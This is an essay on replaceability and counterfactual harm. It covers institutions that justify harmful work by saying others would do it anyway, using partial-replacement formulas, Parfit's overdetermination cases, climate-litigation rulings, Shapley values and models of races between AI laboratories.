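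The displaced applicant has to go somewhere, a difficulty MacAskill only touches on when he notes that replacement can be more complicated than his example. Suppose a charity sector has three posts, and the four best applicants would save ten, nine, eight and seven lives a week. With Sophie, the three posts save 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 lives. Without her, everyone moves up and they save 9 + 8 + 7 = 24, so she adds three lives a week rather than one. The same reasoning weakens the case for George taking his post. If he takes it, the zealous chemist may join another weapons laboratory, and the world then has one more weapons researcher than if George had refused. The older chemist's argument works only if the zealous chemist, having lost the post to George, would leave the field or do less damage elsewhere.

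### The arithmetic of partial replacement

So far, the replacement has been either complete or absent. Most cases lie somewhere between. Let *H* be the harm an institution does by its own work. If it withdraws, others supply a share *s* of that work, and each unit of their work does *h* times as much harm as the institution's. The replacements then cause harm of *s·h·H*, so the harm that withdrawal avoids is

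H − s·h·H = H(1 − s·h).

Suppose others would supply 60% of the work, so *s* = 0.6. If their work is as harmful per unit as the institution's, *h* = 1 and withdrawal avoids 0.4*H*. If it is twice as harmful, *h* = 2 and withdrawal adds a fifth of the original harm, because *H*(1 − 1.2) = −0.2*H*. Withdrawal makes no difference to total harm when *s·h* = 1, or *h* = 1/*s*. With 60% replacement, that happens when *h* is about 1.67.

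| Share replaced (*s*) | Break-even harmfulness (*h* = 1/*s*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.67 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5 |

If others would replace all of an institution's work, its withdrawal increases harm when the replacements are even slightly more harmful. If they would replace only 20% of it, the replacements would have to be more than five times as harmful. An institution that defends its work in this way therefore needs evidence of both how much would be replaced and how much more harmful the replacements would be. Saying that its competitors are less careful addresses at most the second.

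For a single post like George's, which is either filled or not, *s* is the probability that someone fills it. Estimating *s* and *h* separately and multiplying the averages can mislead, because the readiest replacements may also be the least scrupulous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reckless rivals would supply 90% of the work at double the harm, and that otherwise careful rivals would supply 30% at equal harm. The averages, *s* = 0.6 and *h* = 1.5, multiply to 0.9, which would mean that withdrawal helps slightly. But *s·h* is 1.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, for an average of 1.05, so withdrawal makes things slightly worse.

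The formula leaves out every reaction except replacement. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the work done, which is false if one laboratory's results would be enough on their own to cause a catastrophe.

### The moral problem of worse actors

Where *s·h* exceeds 1, an institution that stops doing something harmful makes matters worse. Philosophers have called this the "moral problem of worse actors". Suppose an army captain receives orders to raid a village and thinks the raid is a mistake. If he leads it, a handful of people will die, but if he refuses, a reckless colleague will lead it and hundreds will die.

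Companies face the problem too. Around 2000, the Canadian oil company Talisman held a minority stake in a Sudanese consortium whose revenue helped the government fight a brutal civil war. After a campaign by human rights groups, Talisman sold its stake to India's Oil and Natural Gas Company. The oil kept flowing, the new owner was less sensitive to pressure from campaigners, and the Canadian government lost some of its influence over Sudan.

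Simple principles handle such cases badly. Someone who ignores replacements altogether has to say that George should refuse even if his rival would then develop a weapon that kills hundreds of millions. Someone who counts only outcomes has to say that a commander should lead the massacre of a thousand innocent people if his deputy would otherwise kill the same thousand and break one more person's finger. A moderate position gives weight both to the outcomes and to what one does oneself. The greater the difference between the two outcomes, the stronger the case for doing the work oneself. The work remains objectionable, though, and whoever does it takes on extra duties. On this view, some acts are so terrible that nobody can have a duty to commit them, even to keep out someone worse.

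One of the extra duties is integrity, which here means being faithful to all of one's commitments. An oil company that reluctantly stays in one or two oppressive countries may have integrity, but one that signs contracts with a series of dictators, citing some unnamed competitor each time, does not. Those who do the work also have a duty to say openly that it is bad, which gives others a standard to hold them to. If George tells his friends that he would rather not make chemical weapons, as he should, they can later see whether he works slowly and supports efforts to ban such weapons. Those who do the work should also pay compensation. George might give part of his salary to organisations that help survivors of war, and an oil company should pay much of the cost of helping the people its activities hurt. Even a company that leaves may owe something, because unlike the many companies that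 never came, it had a definite relationship with the people it left to its successor.

Finally, those involved should regulate their own conduct and help to regulate everyone else's. If George halves the harm he does in the post, he widens the gap between himself and his replacement, which strengthens the case for his staying. If he helps to secure an enforceable ban on the weapons, *s* in the formula falls towards zero and his excuse for staying disappears. A company that claims to keep out worse actors but lobbies against rules that would bind them is helping to preserve its own excuse for staying.

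These duties make the argument harder to misuse, but an institution can't use them to work out whether its competitor really is worse, or how much worse it needs to be. The usual advice is to give the replacement less weight the less certain one is about it. Suppose the United States considers ending its support for an oppressive government, and thinks there is a 40% chance that another backer will step in and let promising peace talks collapse. Under the break-even rule, withdrawal would be a mistake only if the new backer's involvement were more than 2.5 times as harmful as continued American support, which it could be if the collapse led to decades more of civil war.

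### Is replacement ever complete?

In a market, complete replacement is less likely than the argument's defenders assume. When one producer withdraws, the price rises a little, so other producers sell more and buyers buy less. Suppose each 1% rise in price increases others' supply by *a*% and reduces demand by *b*%. In a large market, others then replace a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the withdrawn output. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, they replace 60%. Replacement is complete only if buyers do not respond to the price at all, or if other producers can supply any amount at the old price.

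*Impact of the Keystone XL oil pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) estimates that each extra barrel of oil produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.59 barrels and displace 0.41 barrels from elsewhere. If withholding a barrel works the same way in reverse, *s* is about 0.41, and the replacement oil would have to be roughly 2.4 times as damaging as the withheld oil for withholding to backfire. The estimate depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices, which economists know only roughly.

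A US federal appeals court considered the same question in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a dispute over four leases that would extend two very large coal mines in Wyoming. The Bureau had concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change carbon emissions, because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. The court found this assumption, which amounts to *s* = 1, irrational and unsupported by the record, since removing so much coal from the market would raise its price and reduce demand. It did not have to estimate *s* to do so. It ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

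*Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019) concerned a proposed open-cut mine in New South Wales that would produce coal for making steel. The developer argued that if it did not supply the coal, other mines would. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no evidence that new mines abroad would take its place. He also made the moral argument that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project might cause the same one. He refused permission for the mine, partly because of its effects on the landscape and the local community.

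An American case tested the stronger claim that the replacements would be worse. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the government had approved an offshore oil project in Alaska after calculating that emissions would be higher without it, because the substitute oil would come from places with weaker environmental standards. The agency had estimated *h*, but it got *s* wrong by leaving out the fall in foreign oil consumption that higher prices would cause, so the appeals court rejected the calculation.

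Later rulings have gone both ways. In 2024 the English High Court quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, and found a legal flaw in the assumption that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions. The same year, the Full Federal Court of Australia let stand a minister's decisions on two coal-mine extensions, although she had reasoned in part that buyers would get their coal elsewhere. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews, and held that the review of a railway need not cover the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. That makes a challenge like the one in Wyoming harder to win, but the ruling concerns how closely judges should check an agency's work and does not change the economics.

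Arms sales resemble both a market and a single job. One government may be able to replace another completely as the supplier of a particular order of tear gas. But Christensen observes that an extra seller can push prices down, which lets an oppressive regime buy more. He also asks why a regime would choose one supplier over another if the first did not offer something better or cheaper. His main argument concerns "expressed harms", which a sale to an oppressive regime can do to the regime's victims through what it expresses. Unlike many material harms, these add up across sellers. If he is right, when one seller withdraws, its contribution to the total expressed harm would not be replaced, even if another seller supplied the same weapons.

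### "It is going to happen anyway"

In a broader version of the argument, a whole technology is inevitable, so anyone who withdraws can at most change the date it arrives. In 2025 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, published the essay *The future of AI is already written*. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, summarises its message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised three objections to this reasoning in *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025).

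Buterin first objects that this argument assumes a market so full of competitors that someone immediately fills any gap. Some industries are like that, but in AI a few people and companies make a large share of the progress, and the field would noticeably slow down if one of them stopped. The best reply comes from the history of simultaneous invention. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, two scientists independently predicted the planet Neptune in 1846, and the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas found five men who were each credited as the sole inventor of the steamboat. So even a small field can contain several people close to the same result. But a list of parallel discoveries doesn't show how many discoveries had no parallel, and even a replacement who is certain to come may come late. If a rival would do the same ten years of dangerous work but start two years later,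 *s* over the original ten years is 0.8. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that early events strongly affect which technologies develop, though within limits, and that policy can still do an enormous amount to steer them.

His second objection is that people influence one another's decisions. A company that refuses to do something sets an example, which may make later refusals easier even if nobody follows at once. Glover describes a similar process, called a spiral, in which a few people abandon a currency, confidence falls, and more people abandon it. Someone who thinks the outcome is inevitable can reply that competitors may treat a withdrawal as an opportunity. Glover concedes that the example of someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal while most people's would not. The objection is therefore strongest for prominent institutions, which are often the ones that say their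 departure would change nothing.

Buterin's third objection is that Mechanize has options besides carrying on or shutting down. It could build tools that keep humans involved in the work, which might lengthen the period in which people and AI together do better than AI alone. Mechanize had already argued that the choice between full automation and assistive tools is a false one, because full automation will be so much more useful that somebody will build it. It could add that assistive tools may help to produce full automation later. Drago rejects this determinism and holds that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Mechanize's argument would show at most that full automation will arrive eventually. It gives no reason to think that the order in which technologies arrive doesn't matter, or that a company that expects a dangerous technology must help build it.

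## When several institutions contribute to one outcome

The formula for partial replacement assumes that harm grows in proportion to the work done. That assumption fails when several institutions do similar dangerous work and an accident at any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Each director can then claim that the other institutions were already dangerous enough without theirs, and all of these claims may be true.

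Philosophers usually approach the problem through much smaller cases. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, imagines that two men, X and Y, shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. This is *overdetermination*, in which several contributions are each enough to produce an outcome, so removing any one would not change the outcome. In a variation, X poisons him, but Y kills him before the poison takes effect. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can.

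Both cases are problems for the *counterfactual comparative account of harm*, on which an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Net impact applies the same comparison to risk. If X had not fired, Parfit would have died from Y's bullet, so on this account X did not harm him. The same reasoning applies to Y, so it seems that nobody harmed Parfit, even though two people shot him dead. In the poisoning case, Y deprived him of only the few minutes he had left, and X's poison had no time to take effect.

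Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, accepts that describing the death more precisely may show that both men caused it, but this does not show that either did harm. Two bullets leave slightly different wounds from one, so each man helped to cause this exact death, even if the victim would have died anyway. But the victim would have been no better off with slightly different wounds. Similarly, an investigator who traces a pandemic to leaks from two laboratories has found two causes, but still has to ask what difference either laboratory made.

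### Five laboratories

Suppose that each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41.0%. If one laboratory closed and the other four carried on, the risk would be 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%. Each laboratory therefore adds 6.6 percentage points (0.1 × 0.9⁴) to the risk. These five contributions sum to 32.8 points, about eight points less than the total risk.

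A laboratory makes a difference only if it has an accident and none of the other four does, so the sum of 32.8 points is the probability that *exactly one* laboratory has an accident. The rest of the 41.0% is the probability that two or more do, in which case closing any single laboratory would not have prevented the catastrophe.

| Laboratories operating | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the latest to open |
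|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 19.0% | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | 34.4% | 7.3 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | 6.6 points |

If a regulator closes the five laboratories one by one, each closure removes more risk than the one before (reading up the table). The first removes 6.6 percentage points and the last removes 10. A donor who judged a whole campaign against such work by its first closure would therefore undervalue it.

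The effect grows as the work becomes more dangerous. If each laboratory had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 96.9%, and closing one would lower it by only 3.1 points. That is about half the earlier reduction, even though each laboratory is now five times as dangerous. In a reckless enough field, every participant can truthfully claim to make almost no difference to the total risk.

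A laboratory's effect also depends on whether one judges it before or after the event. Suppose that two of the five laboratories have accidents. Neither changed the outcome in hindsight, but each of the five, including the three that had no accident, added 6.6 percentage points of risk beforehand. Overdetermination is therefore less of a problem for net impact, which concerns probabilities, than for claims about who harmed whom. The risk a laboratory adds falls to zero only if it is certain that another will cause the catastrophe.

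These figures also assume that nobody takes over a closed laboratory's work. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that the chance that an act will decide the outcome gives no reason to hold back if someone else would do the same thing instead. Under a scheme that caps carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits, a household that uses less fuel frees permits for other emitters, and total emissions may not change. Venkatesh counts such cases as preemption, but they are also cases of replaceability. If a sixth team would take over a closed laboratory's work at the same level of danger, closing it would not reduce the risk, even if the other four were perfectly safe.

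The differences that institutions make can also sum to more than the total risk. Suppose that five laboratories each publish one step of a method for making a deadly virus. All five steps together create a 10% risk, and any four are useless. Removing any one laboratory would reduce the risk to zero, so each makes a difference of 10 percentage points. Those differences sum to 50 points, which is five times the actual risk.

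### Dividing the total into shares

The first mistake on Parfit's list is the *share-of-the-total view*, on which each of several equal contributors is responsible for an equal part of what they produce together. Dividing the total this way is tempting because the differences the contributors make individually don't sum to it, but Parfit's rescue missions show what is wrong with the view.

Suppose rising water threatens a hundred miners, and four people can raise the lift and save them all by standing on a platform. Three people are on their way, and you could be the fourth. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth rescuer would take your place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, you save 25 lives if you join the three and only ten if you go elsewhere, so you should join them. But going elsewhere would result in 110 people being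 saved rather than a hundred.

Now suppose there is no fifth rescuer, so all hundred miners will die if you leave, but you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the joint rescue is still 25, so the view implies that you should save the fifty and let the hundred die. The view underrates your contribution in cases like this, where nobody can replace you. It also overrates your contribution when someone can.

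*What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a later draft, explains when it is harmless to credit each contributor with an equal share of the total. Suppose many people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for wounded men in the desert. While there is room in the cart, every pint adds the same amount, so the average effect equals the effect of one more pint. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow, so someone who arrives then has no reason to add one, even though dividing the total still gives a substantial average.

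Estimates of the harm done by individual carbon emissions often divide the total harm among the emitters. John Nolt divided the expected harm from American emissions by the number of Americans, and concluded that the average American is responsible for the deaths or suffering of two future people. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, reply that his result could hold even if the total harm would be the same whatever any one American did. Whether one person's emissions change the total depends on how the climate responds to them, which Nolt's calculation doesn't show.

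### What a group does together

Parfit suggested in 1984 that even if neither gunman harmed the victim, they may have harmed him together. The second of the five mistakes he identified was to think that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only that act's own effects matter. He proposed that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To keep innocent people out of the set, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, one could add Fred Astaire to the two gunmen, since the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

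Four years later Parfit withdrew the proposal, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now held that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He had assumed that because the gunmen together acted wrongly, each of them did. But a group can have a property that its members lack; people who are each weak, for example, may be strong together.

The retraction depends on a distinction close to the one between ex post and ex ante judgement. An act is *objectively* right if it is right given all the relevant facts, and *subjectively* right if it is right given the evidence. Parfit illustrates the difference with another mining disaster. Ten men are together in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine men wherever they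 are. You should close the third gate, even though you know that closing one of the others would save all ten.

Parfit concluded that neither gunman acted wrongly in the objective sense, since neither shortened the victim's life. But if neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life, so each acted wrongly in the sense that matters for decisions and blame. If each did know about the other, holding fire could do no harm, and would save the victim if the other man also held fire. So each ought to have held fire if there was any chance the other would too.

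The same argument applies to two laboratories that are each about to run an experiment that would kill everyone. Holding back helps only if the other laboratory does too. But even a one-in-a-million chance of that means that holding back prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation, given a population of eight billion. Parfit notes that the structure of such cases changes if holding back has a small downside, because someone who holds back alone then makes things slightly worse. With stakes this high, the downside would have to be enormous to change the decision.

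Parfit's treatment of collusion is also relevant to institutions. Suppose the gunmen had agreed beforehand to shoot, and neither would have shot without the agreement. The outcome was not yet overdetermined when they agreed, and each made the other more likely to shoot. Each therefore acted wrongly in agreeing, even if his shot later made no difference. If two laboratories enter a dangerous field on the understanding that both will do so, neither can excuse itself by citing the other's entry.

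Other philosophers still defend the idea that groups can cause harm. On Neil Feit's account of *plural harm*, several events together harm someone if they are the smallest collection of events such that, if none of them had occurred, the person would have been better off. The events need not be anyone's acts. In one standard example, Batman has a fatal heart attack at the moment a flaming cannonball hits him.

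Petersson objects that such a collection makes no difference either. He imagines that a journal rejects his paper because two reviewers both recommend rejection, when one would have been enough. Each would have recommended rejection whatever the other did. So if they had not *both* recommended it, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Feit's principle depends instead on what would have happened if *neither* had recommended rejection. Petersson suspects that we overlook this difference because we picture accomplices. When two people plan a murder together, often neither would have acted if they had not both acted.

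Petersson therefore keeps the comparative account and accepts that the gunmen did no harm in its sense, either individually or as a pair. Their acts can still be wrong for another reason. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, suggests that each shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless another cause does so first, and that starting such a process may count against an act.

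He is right about what "if the pair had not occurred" means in his example, but regulators can avoid the difficulty by saying which alternative they have in mind. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) defines harm relative to a specified alternative. Having two reckless laboratories rather than none may cause a disaster, even if having two rather than one makes no difference. An inspector who can close only one laboratory needs to compare two with one, while governments negotiating a treaty to close both need to compare two with none, which is the comparison Feit's principle uses.

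### Reasons not to join in a harm that will happen anyway

Parfit's argument about the slightest chance does not cover cases where an act has no chance of making a difference. In an example Barry and Øverland discuss, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him, and Tom knows that the other fifty people will go ahead whatever he does. Does Tom have any reason to keep his waste out of the lake?

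A sceptic says no, because Robinson is no worse off for what Tom does. Our discomfort may come from the fact that people can rarely be so sure they make no difference. In ordinary cases, that uncertainty gives them a reason not to contribute. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases change nothing, but any purchase might trigger the next order. Barry and Øverland accept that this reasoning often works, but it doesn't apply to Tom, who knows that his load will make no difference. It may also give only a very weak reason when contributions far exceed the threshold, because each one is then very unlikely to be decisive.

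They defend a different reason, whose strength depends on how bad the outcome is and on the probability that one's own act will be among those that *actually bring it about*. If 40 of the 51 loads raise the water over the island, and Tom's is as likely as any other to be among them, that probability is 40/51, or 78%. If he shovels his waste into the lake after Robinson has drowned, the probability is zero and the reason has no force.

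Barry and Øverland support their view by asking who should bear the burden of saving Robinson if that became possible. It seems fair to put much more of it on the people who shovelled waste than on an innocent passer-by. The sceptic has to deny this or explain how people can be liable for joining in when they had no duty to stay out.

The reason is weaker than the ordinary reason against killing. Tom may add his load if he must do so to save someone else's life, but he may not save one person by drowning another who would otherwise have lived. Tidying a friend's garden isn't a good enough excuse for adding the load, and if Tom profits from his digging, he should share the proceeds with the victims or their families.

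One problem with the proposal is that Tom's reason to stay out weakens as more people join in. If a hundred people shovelled waste and forty loads were enough, Tom's probability would fall to 40%. The proposal also gives Tom a reason to stay out even though his joining puts Robinson in no more danger. On this view, a laboratory could have a duty to stay out of a doomed field even if joining it would have no net impact.

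Doomed fields are rarer than they seem, because someone may still intervene. Suppose two laboratories are each certain to cause a catastrophe unless inspectors stop them, and the inspectors have an independent 50% chance of stopping each one. With one laboratory the risk is 50%, and with both it is 75%. The second laboratory adds 25 percentage points, even though either would be enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened. Gunnemyr (2021) makes a related but more general argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. As long as an outcome might or might not occur, acts that bring it closer make it more "secure", which gives people a reason against those acts even if no single act determines whether the outcome occurs.

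Others distinguish these cases by intention. In the 1988 draft, Parfit contrasts a *Causal View*, on which blame depends partly on how much harm someone caused, with a *Kantian View*, on which it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. On the Causal View, we can't say how guilty each gunman is until we solve the puzzle about the two bullets. On the Kantian View, two men who each set out to commit murder, unaware of each other, are each as guilty as any successful murderer, rather than sharing a fixed amount of blame. Parfit prefers the Kantian View, though he doubts that anyone deserves anything.

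Intentions also affect moral judgement in cases of preemption. In one example, Y poisons the water bottle of a man who is about to cross a desert, and Z then punctures it, so the man dies of thirst. Our judgement of Z would depend greatly on whether Z was trying to save the man from the poison, hoping he would find an oasis, or wanted him dead, although the puncture and the death would be the same. Similarly, the founders of a laboratory that displaces a more dangerous rival may have hoped to prevent a disaster or only wanted the rival's customers. Their motives are relevant to the risk only insofar as they help predict what the founders will do next.

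### The Shapley value

There is a way to divide a total that does better than equal shares. The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of what a contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Five laboratories can open in 120 different orders, and each comes first in 24 of them, second in another 24, and so on. Using the additions in the earlier table, each laboratory's value is

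(10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + 6.561) / 5 = 8.19,

or about 8.2 points. The five values sum to the full 41.0.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the Shapley value measures impact better than a simple comparison with the world without the contributor. These values always sum to the total impact. Contributors who add the same amount to every combination receive equal values, regardless of who came first, and a contributor who would add nothing to any combination receives zero. The Shapley value is the only formula that has these properties and also makes a contributor's values in separate projects add up.

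| Five laboratories | Total risk | Difference made by each | Sum of differences | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 10% chances | 41.0% | 6.6 | 32.8 | 8.2 |
| All five necessary | 10% | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Each certain to cause catastrophe | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The bottom row resembles one of Sempere's examples, in which ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at ten million units. If any one of them had held back, the others would still have released it, so the simple comparison assigns no damage to anyone, while the Shapley value assigns one million units to each person.

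Sempere was writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. The movement has generally judged actions by the difference they make. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* opens with MacAskill's statement of this view, that it matters whether good is done and not who does it. Advocates of the Shapley value want it to solve two problems with this approach.

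One problem is double counting. *Shapley values*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, also warns against it. Suppose that saving a life takes a charity to distribute aid, a research group to recommend the charity, a philosopher to popularise giving, and a donor with $5,000. If any one of them were missing, the person would die, so all four can claim to have saved a life, and their annual reports will add up to four lives saved instead of one. The Shapley value gives each of them a quarter of the credit.

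The other problem is coordination. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund project P, which costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If both choose P, each makes a difference of 15, because P needs both of them. Sempere argues that donors who maximise the difference they make will therefore choose P and produce 15 units, when they could have produced 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so donors who maximise Shapley value will choose the separate projects.

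That is a little unfair to donors who look at differences. Suppose Alice doesn't know what Bob will do, and half-funding P achieves nothing. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose P or his own project, the expected total is 12.5 units if she gives to P and 15 if she doesn't. She should choose P only if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Bob will. Parfit discusses a case with the same structure and argues that people who want the best result can usually find it, because the best combination stands out and each can expect the other to aim for it. The Shapley value would be most useful where no combination stands out, or where each donor has reason to think the other won't aim for the best one.

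It can also give odd measures of responsibility. Sempere considers a post at a charity that would produce 100 units of good, with a few qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the charity gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two who never get the job. Applied to George's laboratory, the same method would give part of the responsibility for its weapons to chemists who were only available to replace him. The values also depend on how we count contributors, as Sempere shows by dividing a government into ten agencies. If two of the five laboratories that each published a necessary step merged, there would be four contributors with 2.5 points each. The merged laboratory would get 2.5 points, while the two separate laboratories had four in total for the same published work.

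A more serious objection is that a fair division of credit can be a poor guide to choice. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now complete P and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. If she goes by the Shapley values above, she chooses 10 over 7.5, and the world loses five units of good. Or suppose she can fund either a programme that saves three lives, which another donor is 99.9% certain to fund if she doesn't, or one that saves a single life and has no other donor. Her Shapley value for the first programme is 1.5 lives, so it looks better, but she can expect her money to save only 0.003 lives there. Similarly, when the rescuers have no replacement, each has a Shapley value of 25 lives for raising the lift. A rescuer who went by that value and could save fifty lives elsewhere would leave the hundred miners to die.

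Defenders reply that these calculations misapply the method, because only people whose decisions are still open should count as contributors. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only person with a choice left to make. With a single contributor, the Shapley value is the same as the simple difference, so it favours her completing P. Defenders add that fewer decisions are closed than a single example suggests, because large donors deal with one another year after year, and a donor who always waits for others to pay first may lead them to wait as well.

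The reply defends the Shapley value by making it equal the simple difference when everyone else's conduct is fixed. A donor who can pay to close one of the five laboratories while the other four continue should therefore expect to remove 6.6 percentage points of risk, not 8.2. For governments negotiating over all five, no laboratory's future is fixed, so they should compare the present 41.0% risk with the risk under each agreement they could reach. If they let the laboratories continue but charge them for the risk, they could reasonably base each laboratory's charge on 8.2 points.

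## How other actors respond to an institution's existence

Real laboratories react to their competitors, unlike the five in the example above, which each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whatever the others did. When a new laboratory opens, the others may hurry, copy its methods, or lose staff and investors to it. Anyone can use what it publishes, and its presence can alarm or reassure the public and policymakers. Any of these second-order effects can raise or lower the risk. Economists have modelled the tendency to hurry in the most detail.

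### Haste and the race to be first

A new competitor can make the others hurry and skip tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

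A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s·e* more to it than losing. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

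s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e·n*).

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everything, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the second-best. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team gains nothing by taking even greater risks to overtake it. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

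| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding a team raises the risk in every column, while reducing enmity lowers it. With three teams and *e* = 0.5, the risks fall to 0%, 25% and 32%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries, and merging teams.

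"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that information about teams' capabilities makes an AI race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind, while teams without this information have neither reason.

More teams can make the race safer in one situation. If each team knows only its own capability, skill matters a great deal (*μ* = 4), and enmity is 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

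The model assumes that a new team has the same goals as the others and responds to the same incentives. The founders of a safety-minded laboratory would say that this assumption doesn't hold for their team.

### A more careful entrant

Suppose two teams are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A third team enters with a one-in-three chance of winning, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is only 8%. But its entry may lead the other two to cut corners on safety.

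| Danger if a rival wins, after entry | Risk of catastrophe | First-order effect | Second-order effect | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no added haste) | 16% | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 23% | 18% | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| 26% | 20% | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| 29% | 22% | −7 | +9 | +2 |

In the second row, for example, the risk is ⅓ × 8% + ⅔ × 23% = 18%. If the entrant disappeared but its rivals kept hurrying, the risk would be 23%, so the entrant's first-order effect is −5 points. The entrant also caused its rivals to hurry, which added 3 points, so its net impact is −2 points.

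The entrant's first-order effect improves as its rivals become more reckless, because the teams it keeps from winning are then more dangerous. Its founders could sincerely cite their rivals' recklessness as proof that the world needs a careful laboratory, even if their own entry had caused much of it.

More generally, let *w* be the entrant's chance of winning, *d* the danger if it wins, *r* the original danger if a rival wins, and *h* the danger that haste adds to *r*. Entry lowers the risk only if

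h < (r − d) · w/(1 − w).

With the figures above, the limit is 6 points. If the entrant had only a 10% chance of winning, the limit would be 1.3 points. A careful entrant is therefore most likely to do harm if it is impressive enough to frighten its rivals but unlikely to beat them. Its precautions can put it in this position, because they lower a team's score in the race model. The entrant may also start to hurry, and if that raised its own danger from 8% to 14%, the limit would fall from 6 points to 3.

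### Recent models that change the result

Several economists have published race models since 2025, and they disagree about whether a careful competitor leads its rivals to slow down or speed up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, adding firms shifts more of the industry's resources towards speed, which agrees with the 2013 model. But if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect. In the example above, *h* would then be negative, and the careful entrant would lower the risk both by winning and by leading its rivals to slow down. This depends on rivals believing the commitment,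 because they would have little reason to slow down if the entrant could quietly drop it.

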